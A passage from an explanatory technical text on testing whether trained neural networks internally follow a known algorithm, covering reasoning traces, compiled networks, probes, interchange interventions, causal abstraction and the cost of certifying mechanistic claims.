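This standard is demanding because one bad line makes the whole trace invalid. A trace of 4,000 tokens has about 800 lines, so even at 99.9% accuracy per line, only about 45% of such traces would be valid. A model could therefore imitate A* almost perfectly line by line and still get the low figure. However, a model trained on mazes with narrow corridors solved only 5 of 100 grids without walls, which A* solves easily. That result is harder to reconcile with near-perfect imitation.

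Further training with reinforcement learning could make the traces worse. In the model trained on randomly placed walls, success rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on the other type, success also rose, and validity stayed near 98%. A team that fine-tunes on exact traces and then rewards only answers should recheck the traces afterwards.

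### Networks built to run a known algorithm

Testing the third property directly requires a network whose method is already known. Saldyt and Kambhampati made such networks in *Mind The Gap* (2025) by neural compilation, which calculates a network's weights from an algorithm instead of learning them from examples. They used graph neural networks, which store a list of numbers for each point in a graph and update it using information from neighbouring points.

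One of their algorithms, Bellman-Ford, finds shortest paths by repeatedly improving its estimate of the distance to each point. The compiled version needs only four numbers per point: the distance so far, whether the search has reached the point, the previous point on the path, and the point's own label. A network with about 500 parameters runs the algorithm exactly. They also compiled breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from a starting point one layer at a time.

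They compared these with networks trained in the usual way, with and without traces. They also tested on depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. The table shows average accuracy on graphs larger than those in training.

| Algorithm | Trained with traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 90.1% |
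| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 16.5% |

Some runs with traces used different settings, so the scores aren't good evidence that traces did harm, and they don't suggest that traces helped. The trained networks predicted the algorithm's intermediate states well only in the early steps, even when they had been trained on those states. Their attention, which determines which neighbours a point takes information from, slightly resembled that of the compiled networks at first and then diverged. Networks that matched the algorithm more closely were not reliably more accurate.

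Lack of capacity cannot explain this, since the compiled networks prove that a solution exists. Ordinary training apparently doesn't favour that solution. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued training from the compiled weights, average accuracy fell from 100% to just over 80%, although the results varied widely.

The comparison with a compiled network is limited because such a network is only one way to run an algorithm. A trained network might store the same information in a form that its output layer cannot translate into a trace. Saldyt and Kambhampati raise this possibility for breadth-first search, where accuracy was very high but trace predictions were poor. The networks were also much smaller than language models and had a different design. Still, the experiment clearly shows that training a network on exact intermediate states does not guarantee that it learns the algorithm that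 produced them.

### The case for valid traces

Traces are still a reasonable choice for training. In the word problems, correct traces raised accuracy from 18% to 83% at 20 operations and from 18% to 58% at 23. No other version of the traces did clearly better, and those with more than light damage did much worse. The mazes and some of the question-answering tasks in Bhambri and colleagues' comparison of trace sources are exceptions, but for long calculations the evidence favours valid steps.

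Checking the trace also helps identify correct answers. On the hardest word problems, 94% of answers with a valid trace were correct, compared with 32% of those with an invalid one. Keeping only answers with valid traces would have retained 42% of all answers and raised accuracy from 58% to 94%. However, the checker needs the generator's list of dependencies, and the generator could just as easily supply the answer. For text from outside a simulator, a program may be able to check only a trace's form and arithmetic. On the hardest problems, about half of the invalid traces with correct answers would have passed that check.

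Even so, checking the steps can reveal faults that final-answer scores don't detect. If a model in the shop example starts applying retractions one event late, the trace shows the fault even on logs where the final count happens to be right, before it causes a wrong answer on another log.

Long traces may also be connected to what the network computes, because a transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes its next token. When a problem needs more steps, some of the intermediate results have to pass through the text. The models without useful traces collapsed on longer word problems, which is consistent with this. But the text can carry those results in a form that no checker accepts, as the scrambled traces did. Testing whether a model uses a particular number it has written requires changing that number and seeing whether the answer changes.

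## How an internal match can be tested

The same kind of test works for numbers that don't appear in a network's output. A tester can change the activations that seem to represent the shop's stock level and check whether the network's answer changes as the simulator's would if its stock level were changed in the same way. The tester has to find those activations first, and finding them is weaker evidence of an internal match than it seems.

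### Reading a variable from the activations

To find out whether a network holds the shop's stock after E3, a tester can run it on thousands of logs, save its activations at the end of the third event, and fit a probe that turns them into the stock. The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat{s} = Wz + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $\hat{s}$ is the predicted stock, and $W$ and $b$ come from the fitting. A simulator makes the fitting easy because it supplies the true stock for every log.

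If the probe is accurate on new logs, the activations contain enough information to work out the stock. However, the probe may be calculating the stock itself, because activations that merely store the log's text also determine the stock, and a flexible probe could learn to add and subtract. One check is to fit the same probe to the activations of an untrained network. If it is nearly as accurate there, training contributed little to the probe's accuracy.

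Even if the trained network computes the stock, its later layers may not use the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of information in network activations. It cautions that researchers still need to consider what the presence of information implies.

### Swapping activations between two logs

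An intervention can test whether the network uses the information. In an interchange intervention, the tester runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and copies some of its activations from the source run into the base run. The tester can copy the corresponding variables between runs of the simulator to compute the correct answer, then compare the network's output with it.

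The base run uses the shop's usual five events. In the source log, the shop sells 2 units, sells 3 more, and receives 25, so the stock after three events is 30. The simulator replaces the base's stock of 15 after E3 with 30 but keeps the base's ledger, so E4 is still a duplicate and doesn't change the stock. The shop then sells 4 units in E5, and the run ends at 26.

The tester then copies the activations that supposedly hold the stock from one network run to the other.

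| Network's answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 26 | The network used these activations as the stock |
| 11 | The answer did not depend on these activations |
| 31 | The activations also carried the ledger, so the network counted E4 as a new delivery |

The collector described earlier has no running total to replace, so it would probably answer 11, or something that makes no sense.

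A single successful swap could be luck. Causal abstraction turns the idea into a definition by requiring every such swap to succeed. Let $V$ be a variable in the program and $\Pi(V)$ the activations that are supposed to play its part. For every base $b$ and source $s$,

$$\mathrm{Swap}(\text{program}, b, s, V) = \mathrm{Swap}(\text{network}, b, s, \Pi(V)),$$

where each side is the final answer after the swap. The program is then a causal abstraction of the network with respect to $V$. It leaves out most of the network's detail but correctly predicts the effect of every matching swap. The share of pairs for which the two sides agree is the swap accuracy.

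If the base and the source are the same log, the swap changes nothing, and the equation just requires the network and the program to give the same answer. Causal abstraction therefore includes output agreement. The reverse does not hold, as a tiny network in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, shows. It computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1, using two hidden units:

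$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1, and it is right on all four possible inputs. If the base is $(0, 1)$ and the source is $(1, 0)$, swapping the first variable gives the program two 1s, so it outputs "true". The network has $h_1 = 0.45$ from the source and $h_2 = 0.5$ from the base, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for a swap accuracy of 81.25%.

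The test result depends on which activations the tester assigns to each program variable. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), a looser definition of a match requires only that the network and the program agree under corresponding changes, and does not specify where in the network each variable is. The stricter definition assigns each variable a separate group of activations.

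### Othello and Rayworld

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (October 2026), Brodjian, Hobley and Perona asked whether a tester can also change a simulator state that a probe can read. They trained transformers of about 25 million parameters to predict what happens next in simulated worlds. They kept the main design the same throughout so that differences between the results would come mostly from the worlds.

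The first world was Othello, a game in which players take turns placing tokens on a board of 64 cells. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's tokens, which then change colour. The generator picks every move at random from the legal ones, and the network receives only the list of moves. To test an edit, the researchers flip one token on the simulator's board after 20 moves, which changes the legal next moves. They then make a corresponding change to the network's activations and check whether its predictions change to match the new legal moves.

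The second world, Rayworld, was designed to be closer to video. Two discs move in straight lines at constant speed across a flat area. In the standard version, an observer sends out 128 rays and records the brightness of whatever each one hits, so a frame is a single row of numbers. The observer never measures distance directly. An edit moves one disc, and the network should then predict the row that the simulator would produce next.

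The researchers compared two ways of changing the activations. In probe steering, they fit a probe and then use it in reverse:

$$z^* = z + \alpha W^{+}(s^* - \hat{s})$$

Here $s^*$ is the edited state, $\hat{s}$ is the probe's current reading, and $W^{+}$ turns the difference between them into the smallest change in activations that would shift the reading by that difference. If the step size $\alpha$ is 1, the linear probe's new reading is exactly the edited state. A second version of probe steering uses a more flexible probe and takes 100 small steps.

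The other method uses an inverse map, a small network trained to predict the activations from the simulator's state. The method replaces all the activations at one layer with the ones the network predicts for the edited state. The researchers fitted both methods to ordinary pairs of states and activations, without using the outputs that the edits should produce.

In the table, the probe score is 1 for perfect readings and 0 for a guess that ignores the network. The edit scores run from −1, where the prediction matches the original world, to +1, where it matches the edited one. The researchers counted an edit method as successful if it scored at least +0.4 and cut the error across the whole prediction by at least a quarter.

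| World | Linear probe score | Steering, linear probe | Steering, flexible probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement rule, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
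| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

The probe scores were high in every setting and did not predict which edits would work. In Othello with no flipping, the linear probe recovered the board perfectly, but every edit failed. It was also perfect on an untrained network, because in this version a token's colour depends only on its cell. In Rayworld with 128 rays, a flexible probe scored 0.945 on an untrained network and 0.973 on the trained one.

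Probe steering also failed in every version of Rayworld that described the discs by their exact positions. With a step size of 1, the linear probe read the disc's new position exactly, but the network's predicted frame did not change. The inverse map worked in all these versions, so activations that produced the right frame existed, but probe steering did not find them.

The inverse map can succeed even if the Rayworld network does not work like the simulator. Brodjian and colleagues compared edits at different layers and found that the Othello network seems to assemble a board by about the middle of its eight blocks of layers and then predict from it. The Rayworld network instead seems to shift its recent frames along and gradually refine a picture of the next one. The inverse map apparently works by writing a rough version of that picture, so the network can respond correctly to a simulator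 state without having a similar state of its own.

Failed edits are also hard to interpret. In Othello with the simpler placement rule and no flipping, the inverse map scored −0.03 when fitted to activations from all stages of the game, but +0.86 when fitted only to activations from the move where the edit was made. The first result alone would have suggested that editing this network's board was impossible. The study measured only the next prediction, in one network design, and did not test whether the edited state would continue to develop correctly.

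### Why good prediction may not need the simulator's state

The Rayworld network may lack a simulator-like state because it does not need one. To predict perfectly, a network only has to distinguish between histories that can lead to different futures. Brodjian and colleagues use a definition from computational mechanics, in which two histories $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same causal state if

$$P(\text{future} \mid x, u) = P(\text{future} \mid x', u) \quad \text{for all } u,$$

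where $u$ stands for future inputs from outside, such as the direction of a camera. A perfect predictor has to know which causal state it is in and can forget everything else.

If a shop's log never contains retractions or duplicates, any two histories that leave 12 units in stock have the same possible futures, even though the simulator's ledger grows with every entry. A network could therefore predict perfectly without storing the ledger. Similarly, in Othello with no flipping, a given cell holds tokens of only one colour across all the games, so a network doesn't need to store colour separately from position.

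A larger network would probably not solve this. The trained networks already closed at least 99% of the gap between a guess that ignores the history and the best possible prediction, so storing more of the simulator's state could improve their predictions only slightly.

Changing the training task can improve probe steering. The researchers trained another Rayworld network to predict frames from varying viewpoints. Its internal state was fixed before it received the next viewpoint, so that state had to work for all of them. With 8 rays, the steering scores rose from +0.21 to +0.55 with the linear probe and from −0.07 to +0.42 with the flexible one. The improvement disappeared when the network could use the whole history after receiving the viewpoint.

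This suggests that asking a model more varied questions could bring its internal state closer to the simulator's, but only if the model cannot reread the log after seeing the question. Ordinary transformers can reread the log, so they do not meet this condition.

### The cost of certifying a claim

A test with a limited number of swaps measures only a sample. In November 2026, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, worked out how many trials a tester needs to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. The answer depends on how hard it is to distinguish the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. They call this the information distance:

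$$D^* = \max_{w} \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}\left(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over all mechanisms for which the claim is false, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that use experiment $a$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how well the outcome of one trial distinguishes the two mechanisms.

Suppose the tester wants at most a probability $\alpha$ of accepting a false claim. A procedure that is sure to accept the true claim eventually then needs, on average, at least

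$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If $D^*$ is zero, the tester cannot reliably establish the claim with any number of trials.

With $\alpha$ set to 5%, testing the claim that swapping a particular group of activations works more than 90% of the time takes a minimum of about 180 swaps if the true rate is 95%, where $D^*$ is about 0.017. If the true rate is 91%, the margin above 90% is one-fifth as large and the minimum is about 5,200 swaps, almost thirty times as many.

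The formula also implies that random swaps cannot certify a perfect match. A network whose swaps always succeed is almost indistinguishable from one whose swaps succeed 99.9999% of the time, and the difference can be arbitrarily small, so $D^*$ is zero. Showing only that more than 99.9% of swaps succeed takes about 3,000 swaps without a failure.

He and colleagues also give an exact example of the earlier point that correct outputs cannot distinguish between mechanisms. They designed two systems of noisy on-off units. In one, each of the four units takes input from the other three, so signals travel in loops. The other is a chain in which signals move only forwards. If a tester sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both systems respond with exactly the same probabilities.

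Integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness, is 0.28 bits for the looped system and zero for the chain. If the tester records only these inputs and outputs, $D^*$ is zero for the claim that the looped system's value is above zero. Recording one internal unit is enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

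### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He and colleagues found similar differences in trained language models. They used sentences such as "Anna and Tom were in the kitchen, and Tom gave the plate to", which should continue with "Anna". They swapped the outputs of attention heads between pairs of sentences with different answers and looked for the smallest set of heads whose swap transferred the answer more than 90% of the time.

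Ten training runs of the same small model, Pythia-160m, all reached between 91% and 99% accuracy on this task. Two of the networks needed one head, four needed two and three needed three. For the remaining network, the smallest set the researchers found had five. In one run, the size of the smallest set the researchers found changed twelve times from step 20,000 onward, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

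They then tested the method on seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each audit, they recorded a claim such as "at most three heads are enough" and predicted a range for the number of swaps needed to certify it. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each. For 89% of these claims, the number of swaps fell within the predicted range. Finding promising sets of heads beforehand took much more computation, about 8 million interventions.

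The usual shortcut is to estimate the success rate on a batch of examples and report whether it exceeds the threshold. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method gave the wrong answer 38% of the time with 100 examples and 16% of the time with 2,000.

The audits certify claims far narrower than an internal match. Certifying that three heads are enough to transfer an answer does not show what those heads compute, or whether they process the sentence as a given program would. A team could use the same procedure to certify that certain activations act as the shop's stock in more than 99% of swaps. It would need further certificates for the ledger and any other variable, and each would still allow rare failures.

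### The mapping can do the work

A more basic objection is that if the mapping between the activations and the program's variables can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, assuming that the possible inputs can be listed, that each input produces unique activations at every layer, that every layer can be set to produce any output, and that the network has enough parts in a suitable order.

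The swap can succeed even if the network never used the algorithm. Every input leaves unique activations, so a complicated enough mapping can in effect identify the input, run the algorithm on it, and write activations that make the network give the required answer.

Such mappings can be learned in practice. On a task like the one with Anna and Tom, the researchers found mappings with 100% swap accuracy for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. But when they tested a mapping on names they had not used to fit it, its accuracy was low.

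Philosophers had raised a similar problem long before. An early proposal was that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. Critics argued that this condition was far too easy to satisfy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond by requiring the mapping to preserve cause and effect. They argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

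Many researchers allow only linear mappings, which are too simple to run most algorithms. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also be misleading. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" for singular and plural subjects, then add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output.

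A linear mapping can combine this neuron with the activation direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then also shifts the activations along that direction, which changes the verb. The model therefore appears to use "are" for women, which it never does. The researchers found such false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for an internal match.

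These results weaken claims based on swap accuracy alone, but the test can still be useful. A team can strengthen it by choosing a simple type of mapping in advance, trying the same search on an untrained network, and testing the mapping on kinds of log left out of the fitting. A mapping that works only for the trained network and carries over to new kinds of log is much better evidence than a high score on familiar logs. Brodjian and colleagues fitted their probes and inverse maps without rewarding successful edits, which also makes a false match less likely, although they then chose the layer and other settings largely by edit score.

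Another approach compares two networks without identifying the algorithm either one uses. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built transformers by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using four sorting methods and two counting methods. They made 100 variants of each and measured how similar the networks' activations were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A team could in principle compare a trained model with a network compiled from the simulator this way, but a low score would not rule out that the model implements the same rules differently.

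### Training on the swaps

Instead of searching for a match after training, a team can train the network to have one. The method of Geiger, Wu and colleagues, interchange intervention training, uses the result of each swap as a label:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\bigl(\mathrm{Swap}(\text{program}, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{Swap}(\text{network}_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\bigr)$$

In the shop example, the network would run on both logs, activations from the source log would replace those from the other log, and the loss would fall as the probability of "26" rose. The simulator can compute enough of these labels for training. For the small "and" network, a single update of this kind raised the swap accuracy from 81.25% to 100% without changing any of its ordinary answers.

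One larger experiment used images of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. In the test images, digits appeared in positions where they had never appeared during training.

| Training | Correct answers on test images | Swap accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Also predicting each digit from the activations | 0.0% | 20.5% |
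| Extra images made by exchanging digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange intervention training, also predicting each digit | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The training method in the second row is the closest equivalent to training on a simulator's intermediate states. It rewarded the network for making each digit readable from its activations, but this alone did not improve the network's answers or swap accuracy. Training on the swaps improved both.

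A model trained on extra data can answer correctly without using the intended mechanism. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a language model trained on extra examples answered almost perfectly but had very low swap accuracy. Interchange intervention training brought both scores close to 100%. The method worked less well when a network had to follow commands that required longer action sequences than those in training. Even when the network was also trained to predict the intermediate variables, it reached only 25.8% accuracy.

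The method requires choosing in advance which activations should hold each variable, and a poor choice can ruin the result. In the digit experiment, using later layers did not work. The experiment also required swapping digits between different positions. Without those swaps, the network got only 0.09% of test images right. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different mappings from variables to activations can give different results.

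Each update also takes more computation, because the network has to process both the base and the source. But choosing the activations beforehand largely avoids the objection about complicated mappings, since no search can produce a mapping that performs the computation in place of the network.

Zero loss on every pair guarantees that the program is a causal abstraction of the network for the chosen variable, but checking every pair is rarely possible. The shop's 3.2 million possible logs of five events form about 10 trillion ordered pairs, so a team would have to test a sample.

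### Proofs about outputs and proofs about mechanism

A proof can remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling, but only about the claim it proves. Proving that a network and a program give the same answer to every input does not show that they use the same mechanism, and neither does a perfect score. For example, checking all four inputs of the small "and" network proves that it always answers correctly, but checking its 32 swaps proves that it does not have the proposed mechanism.

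In small worlds, both kinds of proof can be done by checking every case. The 12,000 questions about five balls and two exchanges form 144 million ordered pairs, so a computer could plausibly test every swap of one variable in a small network. With ten exchanges, there are more than $10^{24}$ pairs.

A proof can also work from the network's weights. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network with 13 units that checks whether its first two inputs are equal, whether its last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. They identify the pair of hidden units that holds each intermediate result and explain how the network's states correspond to those of a simple logic circuit. This result is about the network's internal mechanism, but the network is tiny and they chose its weights by hand.

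Large networks have far too many possible inputs to check one by one. Neural-network verification instead tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, and He and colleagues note that researchers now apply it to circuits as well. Such a proof covers only the property it states, so proving that a circuit gives the same outputs as the full network does not show that either one follows the simulator's rules.

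A proof about mechanism also applies only to the weights it covers. In the Pythia run where accuracy stayed above 94%, the smallest set of heads kept changing as training continued. Any further training could therefore invalidate the proof, even if the model's answers stayed the same.
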